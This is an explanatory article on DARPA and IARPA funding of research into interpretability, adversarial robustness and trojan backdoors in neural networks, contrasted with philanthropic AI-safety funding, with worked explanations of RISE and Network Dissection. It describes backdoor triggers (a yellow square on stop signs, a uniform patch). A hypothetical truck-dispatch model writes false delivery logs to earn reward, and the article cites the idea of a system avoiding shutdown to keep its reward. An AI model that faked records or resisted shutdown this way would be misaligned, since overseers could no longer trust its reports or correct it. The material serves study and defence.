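# DARPA and IARPA as early funders of academic research on interpretability, robustness and backdoors in machine learning

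## How DARPA and IARPA fund university research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are US government agencies that pay outside scientists and engineers to do research, DARPA for the Department of Defense and IARPA for the intelligence agencies. Between 2015 and 2025, both funded research on problems in machine learning, where a computer system learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These systems had become good at recognizing images and speech, but their builders could seldom explain why a system gave a particular answer, prove that it would behave safely, or tell whether somebody had tampered with it. DARPA addressed some of these problems through the programs Explainable AI (XAI), Assured Autonomy, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), and IARPA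 did so through Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI).

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The agency has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversee its budget and spend it mainly through contracts; in fiscal year 2020, companies did 62 percent of the research and universities did 18 percent. IARPA opened in 2007 on DARPA's model, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* (2016). Its total budget is classified, though many of its programs are not.

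### From a pitch to an end date

Both agencies organize their spending into programs, which are funded efforts of fixed length with a stated goal, each run by one program manager. Many managers are professors on leave. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, managed a DARPA program from 2011 to 2014. In *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021), she wrote that Tufts kept paying her salary, DARPA reimbursed the university, and she kept her tenure. Managers serve limited terms. At DARPA, the limit was six years in Fisher's time, and the manager's badge showed the end date. DARPA now offers two years with a possible extension to four, according to its page *What is a Program Manager?*. A typical IARPA program lasts three to five years, according to that agency's *A Day in the Life of a PM*.

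A new manager first has to persuade the agency to back an idea. At DARPA, the manager presents it to the heads of the agency's offices for half an hour, then takes questions for another half hour. Managers prepare by answering a list of questions from George Heilmeier, a DARPA director in the 1970s: What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it today? Who cares? What will it cost? What are the mid-term and final "exams"? IARPA asks its candidates the same questions.

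If the leadership agrees, the manager writes a public solicitation, called a broad agency announcement, which sets out the goal and invites teams to propose ways of reaching it. Fisher calls it a "meta-grant proposal". Around the same time, the manager holds a proposers' day to explain the idea and take questions. A panel of government experts helps judge the proposals, and the agency signs agreements with the winners, whom it calls performers. A performer can be a university, a company or a consortium of both. XAI's manager expected eight to twelve such teams to build explainable systems, each pairing a machine-learning group with specialists in how people use computers (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposers' day slides).

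For example, in the solicitation *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA split the work into technical areas that teams could bid on separately. One area covered developing theories and defenses, and the other covered building a testbed for the defenses. No team could hold both, because it would have been evaluating its own defenses. The plan ran for 48 months in three phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, each with a numerical target.

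The main target shows how concrete these "exams" can be. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M its accuracy under the same attack with the performer's defense. The score is

(M − P) / (N − P),

which is the share of the lost accuracy that the defense wins back. Suppose an attack drags a model from 90 percent down to 10 percent. A defense that restores it to 34 percent scores 0.3, the mark DARPA wanted teams to pass in the first phase. The last phase demanded more than 0.95, which in this case means more than 86 percent. That was a lot to ask of a field that DARPA itself, in the same document, described as increasingly pessimistic about defenses.

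Usually several research teams work on the same problem using different methods, and each has to show progress to keep its funding. TrojAI was meant to be more collaborative. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued in partnership with IARPA, stated that the winning applicants would not compete with each other but would meet weekly, share their findings and release code regularly. Testing still introduced some competition. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter.

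These programs differ most from ordinary academic work in their testing. A test and evaluation team, independent of the performers, measures what they deliver. In TrojAI, the performers submitted software, and the testers ran it on their own machines against AI models the performers had never seen. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, put testing at a fourth of the budget and said the agency decided every six months whether to continue a contract, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). He told Trajectory Magazine that about a fifth of IARPA's programs, and as many as half of its individual research efforts, ended short of a solution. He thought a failure rate of only 10 percent would mean the problems were too easy.

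DARPA says its programs last three to five years on average, after which it moves the resources to other priorities. End dates can change. The Army Research Office planned TrojAI as a two-year effort, but IARPA extended it in 2022 with a second phase.

### How this differs from a grant

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that supports university science, is better known among academics for investigator-led grants, in which a professor picks the question, writes a proposal and, once funded, largely steers the work. According to the Congressional Research Service, NSF program managers generally inherit existing programs, must use panels of peer reviewers, and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings. DARPA's managers create their own programs, can choose whether to consult reviewers, and can end a project that is going badly if the agency's leadership agrees.

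A team funded under DARPA's GARD program had to hold a call with the program manager and submit a financial report every month, submit a technical report every quarter, attend evaluation meetings twice a year, and hand over its source code. In return it got a common set of tests and a dozen or so other groups working on the same problem, which a single grant rarely provides. But the agency chooses the problem, and Matheny admitted there was "always a tension" between his managers and academics, whose interests were broader than national intelligence. The Congressional Research Service also reports the criticism that, because serving and former DARPA managers suggest the new ones, the agency may keep drawing on the same network of researchers.

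A philanthropic grant comes from a private donor or foundation. The donor need not announce a public competition or convene a panel, and can support a person or an institute for years without setting a numerical target. Some foundations hold open calls much like NSF's, and others contact a researcher whose work they admire.

### Networks, explanations, attacks and proofs

All four programs dealt with neural networks or machines that contain them. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. In a network that reads traffic signs, a photograph goes in as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each color. The smallest part of the network, a unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.1 and weights of 2 and −3, the sum is 1.3. In a common design, the unit passes the sum to the next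 layer of units if it is above zero, and passes zero otherwise. The last layer produces a score for each kind of sign, and the highest score is the network's answer.

The network's weights start out random, so its answers are worthless. During training, a computer runs the network on thousands of labeled photographs, compares each answer with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, errors become rare. The weights then stay fixed, and the network is ready for new photographs.

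The weights of a trained network are hard to read because nobody wrote them. A programmer who built a sign reader by hand might include the rule "red and eight-sided means stop", and a colleague could find that line and check it. A trained network has no such line. Whatever it has learned about octagons is spread across many weights that also help to recognize other signs, so printing out every number would not show how it recognizes a stop sign.

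An explanation of a model's output is extra information that helps a person see why the model gave that output. For the stop sign, it could be a copy of the photograph with shading over the pixels that most raised the "stop" score. Gunning also wanted XAI to help users learn when a system succeeds and when it fails, so that they would know when to trust it. An explanation can look convincing without helping users learn this.

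An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. For example, an attacker might slightly lighten some pixels in a photograph of a stop sign and slightly darken others. A person still sees a stop sign, but the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. Each change is tiny, but a photograph has thousands of pixels, and the attacker chooses the changes so that they all push the network's scores toward the wrong answer. Robustness is the degree to which a model stays correct when its inputs are altered or unusual.

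In a trojan attack, also called a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model itself before it is deployed. The Army Research Office gave the example of an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs to the training data, each with a yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit sign". The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly and passes its tests, but when the attacker sticks a yellow note on a real stop sign, a self-driving car drives past without stopping. The note is the trigger, the pattern that activates the hidden behavior. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives a military example, in which a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

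Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. For example, a line of algebra proves that 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3 for every x between 0 and 1, without testing individual values. For the sign reader, one might want to prove that changing any combination of pixels by one brightness level each will never make it misread a certain stop sign. Testing cannot establish this, because even a gray picture of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 10^488 variants if each pixel can go up a level, go down a level or stay the same.

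### What researchers knew by 2016

Adversarial examples were the best documented of these problems. In 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a computer search to find changes to images that people could hardly see but that made a network misclassify images it had previously classified correctly. The same altered image often fooled a second network, even one trained on different pictures. The weakness was therefore not specific to one set of weights, and an attacker might not need access to the target network. DARPA's GARD solicitation lists such "blind" or transfer attacks among the threats that a defense should withstand.

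How to test explanations was less settled. Gunning showed proposers a chart that plotted the accuracy of various learning methods against their explainability, and he marked the explainability "notional". He planned to use the program's first phase to define common test problems and ways of measuring whether an explanation worked.

Formal verification had a longer history in ordinary software, where many engineers thought it fit only for toy problems. Fisher's DARPA program partly changed that view. In 2017, professional hackers with privileged access to one part of a helicopter's mission computer tried to break out of that part and disrupt the helicopter in flight, and failed. But people had written that software line by line with verification in mind, whereas a verifier of a trained network has only the weights to work with.

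*BadNets*, the first paper to demonstrate a trojan in an image classifier, appeared in 2017. Reese and colleagues describe research on attacks and defenses as still at an early stage when TrojAI began.

The table gives planned dates for XAI and GARD. GARD's performers built a shared testing platform called Armory, which DARPA's *GARD* now makes available to other researchers. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* reports that TrojAI's research teams finished in December and that its testers were due to finish early the next year. That was most likely December 2024, because the program was still running test rounds in October 2024.

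| Program | Agency | Dates | Question | Who tested the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017–2021 (planned) | Can a learning system explain itself well enough for users to know when to trust it? | A government evaluator |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | From 2017 | How can engineers show that a machine is safe when part of its control is learned? | — |
| GARD | DARPA | Solicitation February 2019; 48 months from December 2019 (planned) | Can defenses hold against broad classes of deceptive input? | A government evaluator, on a testbed built by performers |
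| TrojAI | IARPA | Solicitation May 2019; research from 2020 to about the end of 2024; final report January 2026 | Does a finished model contain a trojan, and can anyone remove it? | Four teams: Sandia National Laboratories, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins |

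## Why the agencies and people worried about catastrophe paid for similar research, 2015–2019

While DARPA and IARPA were planning these programs, a few private donors began funding research on similar questions because they feared that a future AI system could cause a global catastrophe. The agencies and the donors both wanted to know what a trained network had learned and whether it could fail after passing its tests, but their founding documents describe different failures and different victims.

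### What the agencies wanted to prevent

XAI was for people who have to act on a machine's advice. In the August 2016 solicitation, Gunning gave the example of an intelligence analyst whose software recommends certain activity for further investigation. She needs to know why the software picked it to decide whether to pursue it. His other example was an operator who tests a new autonomous system and must decide how to use it on future missions. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) added that the analyst's software often raises false alarms. She might trust a bad recommendation or ignore a good one even if nobody attacks the system.

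The case for DARPA's Assured Autonomy program did not depend on an adversary either. The agency's briefing for proposers cited press coverage of the investigation into a fatal Tesla crash. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, argued that existing safety standards suited machines with a human in control, and that engineers applying them assumed a machine would stop learning once it was in service. One alternative was to show that a driverless vehicle has no more accidents per thousand miles than a human driver. In its launch statement, DARPA (2017) objected that this would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation needs fewer trials but gives little confidence about rare, severe events. Neema wanted evidence that a system meets safety goals its engineers have stated explicitly.

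GARD and TrojAI did address attacks by an enemy. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), GARD's manager, Hava Siegelmann, warned of "the chaos that could ensue in the near future" as attacks matured and machine learning spread into critical infrastructure. The agency illustrated the danger with a misread stop sign.

TrojAI dealt with attacks on a model that happen before the buyer receives it. IARPA was asking industry for help in December 2018, according to FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks* (2018). In the solicitation that followed, the U.S. Army Research Office described vendors and public collections of models that might be "malicious, compromised or incompetent". An attacker could also alter a model while a vendor stored it or while it was being sent to the user. Many buyers adapt a public model instead of training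 one from scratch, and a trojan can survive the adaptation. The training data may run to a billion items, too many to clean. The program therefore started with a buyer who has the finished model and must decide whether to deploy it.

IARPA's example of the military patch shows the risk to an intelligence agency. Enemy soldiers who knew about the patch could sew it on and pass as civilians. The example comes from IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), published several years into the program, whereas the 2019 solicitation used only the stop sign example.

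### What the donors wanted to prevent

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference on the future of AI. Many researchers then signed an open letter on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. According to Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, Elon Musk then committed $10 million for research. The institute used the money for a three-year grant program on "robust and beneficial AI". Open Philanthropy paid for part of the program, and a panel of experts helped select the winners.

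The same year, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out the argument that worried these donors most, which came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asked readers to imagine an extremely capable AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Such a system might turn the Earth into paperclips. It would understand what its designers wanted but pursue the goal they had actually given it, and people would be in the way. Open Philanthropy called the argument "highly speculative" but thought the risk worth preparing for. It also listed deliberate misuse as a risk, such as governments using AI as a weapon or for social control.

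Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, focused on "transformative AI" in his May 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He did not think the risks applied to the systems of 2016, and he guessed that a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, partly because people would take precautions. But he thought the harm would be so large that even a small chance of it justified a lot of effort.

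Karnofsky also listed technical problems that researchers could start on immediately, including making machine learning more transparent, making it robust to large changes in its inputs, and formally verifying neural networks. Within three years DARPA had launched a program on each of these subjects. The two funders may have chosen them independently, since computer scientists were already working on all three. Their interests also overlapped less than the shared terms suggest, because Karnofsky's robustness was about systems meeting unfamiliar conditions, while GARD's was mainly about deliberate attempts to fool them.

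The most technical of the safety documents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, had been scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot in an office. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. If it learned its job in a factory, it might use cleaning materials that are too harsh for an office. It might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting. It might also throw out somebody's phone if it can only occasionally ask people which things they want to keep.

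"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) contains very little about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing accidents did not require such extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They considered small accidents a concrete threat and found the risk of larger ones harder to gauge. They also treated security (what can a malicious adversary do to a system?) and transparency (what is a complicated system doing?) as related topics outside their five main problems. Much of what the agencies would fund fell under these two topics, with GARD and TrojAI in security and XAI in transparency.

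### The two sets of motives compared

| | The agencies' programs | The safety documents and grants |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | In XAI and Assured Autonomy, a learned system that people misjudge or cannot verify. In GARD and TrojAI, an enemy who alters the inputs or the model. | A mistake in design or training that leaves a system with the wrong goal or unprepared for its surroundings. Open Philanthropy adds deliberate misuse. |
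| Whom the research protects | Mainly the analyst, operator or agency that uses the system, and people nearby, such as other road users | For Amodei and colleagues, anyone a badly designed system might harm. For Open Philanthropy, humanity. |
| Size of the harm | A failed mission, a crash, disrupted infrastructure | From a broken vase to human extinction |
| Time horizon | Attacks and failures that exist already or are expected soon; programs planned for two to four years | Amodei and colleagues start with problems that researchers could test in 2016. Karnofsky looks 20 years ahead and thinks the wait could exceed 100. |
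| Test of success | Measurements by an evaluator, such as whether users decide better or a detector spots a trojan | No common test. Amodei and colleagues propose experiments; Karnofsky also counts growth in the number of people working on the problem. |

The difference in time horizon largely explains the difference in tests. An evaluator can plant trojans in some models, leave others clean, and count how often a detector tells them apart, but nobody in 2016 could measure whether a grant had made a catastrophe in 2036 less likely. Karnofsky accepted this, but argued that even a project that proved useless could help build a community of researchers who would be there when the danger came closer. A program manager with a mid-term exam to pass could hardly offer that as a result. Karnofsky also noted that government funders interested in these risks seemed to operate "under heavy constraints",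 though he did not specify them.

The agencies were less preoccupied with enemies than the table suggests. Assured Autonomy and *Concrete Problems* were both about machines that learn and then do unintended damage in conditions their designers did not foresee. Amodei and colleagues praised earlier engineers for formally verifying the federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but remarked that these engineers had done little on modern machine learning, where formal verification was often not feasible. Neema's Assured Autonomy program took on that problem a year later.

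### A model that behaves well until a condition is met

Suppose an army buys a model that dispatches supply trucks and records their deliveries in a log. The model does well in every test, but after some months in the field, the log shows deliveries that never took place.

One possible cause is sabotage. An employee of the supplier may have planted a trojan by training the model to record false deliveries whenever an order contains a certain code, called the trigger, and the enemy may have found a way to get that code into orders.

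The other possible cause is the way the supplier trained the model, which could produce this behavior without anyone planting or wanting it. The supplier used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, and gave the model one point for each delivery in the log. During training and testing, the model could not edit past entries or add its own, so it could earn points only by getting trucks to depots. Then a software update in the field let it write to the log directly. A sufficiently capable model, or one that keeps learning in service, could discover that a false entry earns the same point as a real delivery.

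Karnofsky described the same mechanism in 2016. A future system might maximize its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and might also avoid being switched off, because being switched off would end the reward. It could look safe in testing if it did not yet have the skill or access to do these things.

The two cases look alike to the army, but some defenses work against only one of them. Guarding the training data, checking that the model has not changed since it left the supplier, and comparing it with a trusted copy all help against the saboteur. None of these helps in the second case, because the data were clean, nobody altered the model, and the trusted copy has the same flaw. Filtering strange codes out of the orders would keep the trigger from reaching a trojaned model, but a model that has learned to pursue log entries needs no trigger. The supplier might fix the second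 model by changing the reward so that a point requires a signed receipt from the depot, but a saboteur would still train the model to make false entries.

Searching for the trigger is a harder defense to classify. The Army Research Office explained that a good trigger is rare in ordinary use, so that the trojan does not activate during testing, and is preferably something the attacker can produce at will. A detector can therefore look for a small, unusual feature that flips the model's answer. In the second case, the condition is permission to write to the log. This is not a feature of any order, and it is always present after the update, so a detector that looks for odd codes would find nothing.

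The Army Research Office planned to give TrojAI's teams about 1,000 models at the first stage, each labeled as containing a trojan or not. The testers could make as many of these as they liked because they knew how to plant a trojan. Making 1,000 models with unintended goals would have been harder, since the testers would have had to produce the goals through training and then work out which models had them.

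Other defenses work in both cases. A separate program that compares the log with each truck's position will catch false entries, whatever led the model to make them. DARPA had a similar aim when it announced Assured Autonomy, because it wanted operators to be able to tell whether a system in service was still working reliably and to act if it was not. A proof that the model can never write to the log would also cover both cases, but only if someone thought to ask for it. Explanations are less certain to help. An analyst who asks why the model sent each truck where it did during the tests may get only sensible answers from either model, because both were sending trucks to the right depots at that stage.

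Direct inspection of the finished model offers both groups the most. TrojAI's rules pushed researchers in this direction because their software could not use the training data or training records, or rely on knowing how the attacker had inserted the trojan. If a method met those conditions and found in the weights a rule such as "if the log is writable, fake the delivery", it would work whether or not a person had wanted the rule there. But TrojAI began with small image classifiers, which do not pursue goals over a series of actions. Finding a yellow square in such a network is weak evidence that the same method would find a goal in the truck dispatcher.

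### The people involved

Solicitations and launch statements give official reasons, and they were written partly to attract research teams and justify spending. The officials and scientists involved may have had other reasons. At least one researcher dealt with both kinds of funder. Open Philanthropy published notes from an April 2014 conversation with Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, as part of its early research on AI risk. Three years later Gunning listed him on the university's XAI team, which was building explanations to help test pilots decide whether to accept an autonomous system. Talking to a foundation does not commit anyone to its views, so this shows only that both funders valued his expertise.

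Other academics were probably in a similar position. In early 2016 Karnofsky's staff asked 35 AI researchers to discuss the risks of AI, and 25 did. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. The staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, but most of the researchers had not spent long thinking about the risks. Some researchers the staff suspected of being highly skeptical had declined to talk, so the 25 may have been less skeptical than the field as a whole. A professor who had not decided whether AI might cause a catastrophe could still take money from either funder to study robustness.

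IARPA's leadership is weak evidence that concern about catastrophe motivated TrojAI. Jason Matheny, who was running the agency in 2017, was no longer its director when the TrojAI solicitation came out in May 2019. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) names Stacey Dixon as director that April. Jeff Alstott, the program's first manager, is named on the solicitation and was still listed on the program's page, IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, in late 2020. On that page, IARPA described the goal as combating attacks by an adversary who disrupts training, and did not give Alstott's personal reasons. The public case for TrojAI was about tampering, and attributing a concern about catastrophe to Alstott would be a guess.

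### Unrealistic attackers and unwelcome users

One objection to the security case for this research is that its attackers are implausible. Many early experiments on adversarial examples altered a digital image already inside the system. Somebody who can alter a car's camera feed this way has broken into the car's computer, and might find it simpler to tamper with the brakes. DARPA made part of this objection itself when it solicited proposals for GARD. It wrote that attack methods often unrealistically assumed unlimited resources, and that common measures of robustness were simplistic and not very relevant to security. It also wrote that much of the work on images used datasets too simple to test defenses for large systems.

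DARPA responded by asking for more realistic attacks. GARD's scenarios would include stickers on real street signs, attackers who know almost nothing about the model, and limits on time and computing power. TrojAI can be defended against the charge of implausibility on other grounds. A reviewer might find ordinary malicious code that a supplier hid in its software, but a trojan has no line of code to find. The supplier need not intend sabotage either, because planting a trojan may take only a few doctored pictures in a public dataset that the supplier then uses in good faith.

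Researchers can also defend this work without assuming an attacker. If faint changes to a few hundred pixels make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the network has not learned what people use to recognize a stop sign, and dirt or rain might expose the same weakness. DARPA wanted GARD's methods to help with such everyday disturbances too. This is a good reason to study adversarial examples, but researchers who rely on it have to show that a network trained to resist the worst possible pixel changes also copes better with dirt and rain, which it might not.

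Another objection is that a robust model does what its owner wants even when other people try to stop it, whoever the owner is. That is welcome in a hospital, but when a police force uses a model to track dissidents by camera, the people trying to fool it may be the ones who deserve protection. In the military patch example, removing the trojan helps whichever army has the model sort soldiers from civilians more reliably, and what happens to the people labelled as soldiers depends on that army. Some of the research that would reduce accidents could therefore also make weapons and surveillance more effective, and Open Philanthropy had listed both among its worries in 2015.

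Defenders of the agencies can reply that an unreliable military system also endangers bystanders, since a classifier that an enemy can manipulate could mislabel civilians as soldiers. The results were also not reserved for the military. The Army Research Office wanted TrojAI's teams to publish their source code under a license that would let anyone use it, including hospitals and carmakers. These replies are strong when the owner's purpose is acceptable and the worry is error, but they don't address the danger to the dissident, which is greater when the system works.

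The safety researchers had the same gap. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a harmful result that differed from what the designer had in mind, so a surveillance system that finds dissidents as intended is not an accident. They listed abuse as a separate problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of their definitions with real cases to look for aspects of the harm that such frameworks did not adequately address. Karnofsky counted misuse among the gravest risks, but to address it he mainly wanted to fund people who would study strategy and policy. He thought technical work on accidents might help only indirectly, because if accidents turned out to be easy to prevent, more people could work on misuse.

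## The Explainable AI program and its tests on users, 2015–2021

DARPA started planning XAI in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers before asking for proposals, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), who had managed, evaluated or advised the program. Research began in May 2017 with twelve teams. Eleven built systems that could explain their decisions, and the twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory, which built none of the systems, was the program's evaluator.

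Most of the development teams combined several institutions. For example, the University of California, Berkeley worked with Boston University, and the defense contractor Raytheon BBN worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gunning had told bidders to expect between $800,000 and $2 million a year for each team. At those rates, eleven teams would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years, not counting the psychologists and the evaluator.

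The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a system picked out items of interest from large collections of images, video or text, and a person decided which ones to pursue. In autonomy, a system learned to control a simulated vehicle or play a strategy game, and a person decided what to let it do next. Three teams worked on both, five on data analysis only, and three on autonomy only.

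DARPA expected explanations to come from three strategies. Deep explanation meant changing a neural network to make it learn features a person could recognize, or produce an explanation along with its answer. Raytheon BBN's system, for example, was meant to label an object a bicycle and list its two wheels and handlebars as the reasons. The interpretable-models strategy used models whose structure people can read, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. In model induction, researchers left the original system unchanged, fed it many inputs and used the outputs to infer a simpler account of what it was doing. LIME, a method from 2016, does this by fitting a simple model around a single prediction.

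### Why "explainable", and why users were the test

Gunning and Aha wrote that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations, and because the program drew on research into how people explain things to each other. As support, they cited the first AI systems, which followed logical rules and could print out each step of their reasoning, but a summary of a system's inner workings often failed to give users the understanding they needed.

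This choice also determined how the results would be tested. Gunning and Aha thought the only proper test of an explanation was whether it helped somebody, though they admitted that an automatic measure would be convenient. The evaluator's framework therefore covered whether users were satisfied with the explanation, could predict what the system would do in a new situation, performed their own task better, and knew when to rely on the system and when to ignore it. Gunning's original plan offered "extra credit" if users could also correct the system's mistakes.

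The first round of experiments had four conditions. In the first, users received an explanation with every decision the system made. In the second, they used the same system without explanations, so that researchers could measure what the explanations contributed. The third left out parts of the explanation to find out which parts helped. The fourth, the control, used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Researchers needed this control because making a system explainable might make it less accurate, and users might do better with a more accurate system without explanations.

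### RISE: finding the important part of a picture

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) at Boston University developed *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which explains an image classifier's scores using only its inputs and outputs. They credited the XAI program with partial support. The method hides random parts of a photograph, runs the classifier on what remains and records its score for a label such as "cow". After thousands of repetitions, it marks as important the pixels that tended to be visible when the score was high.

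The importance S of a pixel λ is

S(λ) = [1 / (E[M] × N)] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ).

Here, I is the photograph, and the sum runs over all N masks. Each mask Mᵢ is 1 where it keeps a pixel and 0 where it hides one. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the photograph by the mask, pixel by pixel, and f is the network's score for the result. E[M] is the average share of masks that keep a given pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if mask values are only 0 or 1, the formula amounts to the average score across the masks that keep the pixel.

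Suppose a photograph contains a black sheep, a white sheep, grass and sky, and the network thinks there is a cow in it. There are six ways to keep two of these regions and hide the other two:

| Regions kept | Score for "cow" |
|---|---|
| Black sheep and white sheep | 0.6 |
| Black sheep and grass | 0.8 |
| Black sheep and sky | 0.7 |
| White sheep and grass | 0.1 |
| White sheep and sky | 0.2 |
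| Grass and sky | 0.3 |

Each region appears in half of the masks, so E[M] × N is 0.5 × 6, or 3. The importance of the black sheep is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.7. The white sheep gets 0.3, and the grass and sky get 0.4 each. The network has apparently misclassified the black sheep as a cow. Only the differences between regions are informative. Much of the sky's 0.4, for example, comes from the mask that it shared with the black sheep, so the score does not mean that the network detected a cow in the sky.

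Petsiuk and colleagues found this mistake in ResNet50, a widely used network. It recognized the white sheep in a photograph but confused the black one with a cow, possibly because its training pictures included few black sheep. An engineer could use the map to decide which pictures to add.

In practice, the researchers drew each mask on a grid of 7 by 7 squares, kept each square with a probability of one half, stretched the grid smoothly over the picture and shifted it by a random amount. They did this because hiding individual pixels at random would cover the picture in speckles, and a network can react erratically to such small changes. They used 8,000 masks per picture for ResNet50, so explaining one answer meant running the network 8,000 times. Even then, some of the maps were noisy. *Explaining What Machines See*, a 2025 review that still covers RISE, describes its maps as noise-free,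 a claim its inventors did not make.

To check the maps, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels from each picture, starting with those the map rated most important, and plotted how fast the network's score fell. If the map is right about which pixels the network relies on, the score should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. For ResNet50, the average area was 0.108 with RISE, 0.122 with LIME and 0.123 with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internal values. RISE also scored best when the researchers added pixels to a blurred picture instead of deleting them. Its lead was consistent but fairly small.

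They preferred these tests to human judgment because people can misjudge an accurate map. If a network recognized a car partly by the road underneath it, a map highlighting the road would be right about the network, but a person grading the map would mark it down. Deleting pixels tests whether a map is faithful to the network, but DARPA wanted user studies, which test whether people make better decisions with the map.

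### Network Dissection: labeling units inside a network

RISE explains one answer at a time without looking inside the network, whereas Network Dissection tries to find out what individual units respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues released the method in April 2017, a month before XAI's research began, and their paper, *Network Dissection*, did not list the program among its funders. The program did support the method's later development, and the same MIT researchers credited it in a longer version that November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), and again in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020).

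Bau and colleagues studied image networks in which each unit responds to the same pattern at every position in a picture, so its output is a rough map of where that pattern appears. They compared these maps with a collection of images labeled for 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, objects and scenes. Most labels marked the exact pixels that showed the concept.

For each unit k, they set a threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent of its values exceeded. Call the area above the threshold Mₖ, and the area labeled with a concept c L꜀. The score for the match, known as intersection over union, is

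IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L꜀| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L꜀|.

The numerator counts the pixels in both areas, the denominator counts the pixels in at least one of them, and both sums run over the images with relevant labels. If a unit responds strongly to 200 pixels across the collection, lamps cover 300 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both areas, the score for "lamp" is 100 / (200 + 300 − 100) = 0.25. If ceilings cover 2,000 pixels, of which 80 are among the unit's 200, the score for "ceiling" is 80 / 2,120, or about 0.038. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and they kept the concept with the highest score, so this unit would be a lamp detector.

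Two areas of the same size meet that standard if they overlap by only about 8 percent, so a "lamp detector" could respond mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues found that a different threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge the labels for a network called AlexNet. For units in its last image-processing layer, the judges accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels, against 82 percent of those written by people. The method also cannot label a unit with a concept that is missing from its collection.

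One experiment tested whether single units were worth labeling. Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of units was just as meaningful as any one of them. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last image-processing layer with 256 mixtures, using a rotation that preserved all the information. The next layer could reverse the rotation, so the network would give the same answers. But the mixtures detected 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the original units. This showed that the original units were more meaningful than the mixtures, and that two networks with identical answers can differ greatly in how easily people can interpret them.

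Researchers have since applied this kind of labeling to more than single units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also covers combinations of units and the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a layer's activity into parts that people may be able to interpret.

### What happened when people used the explanations

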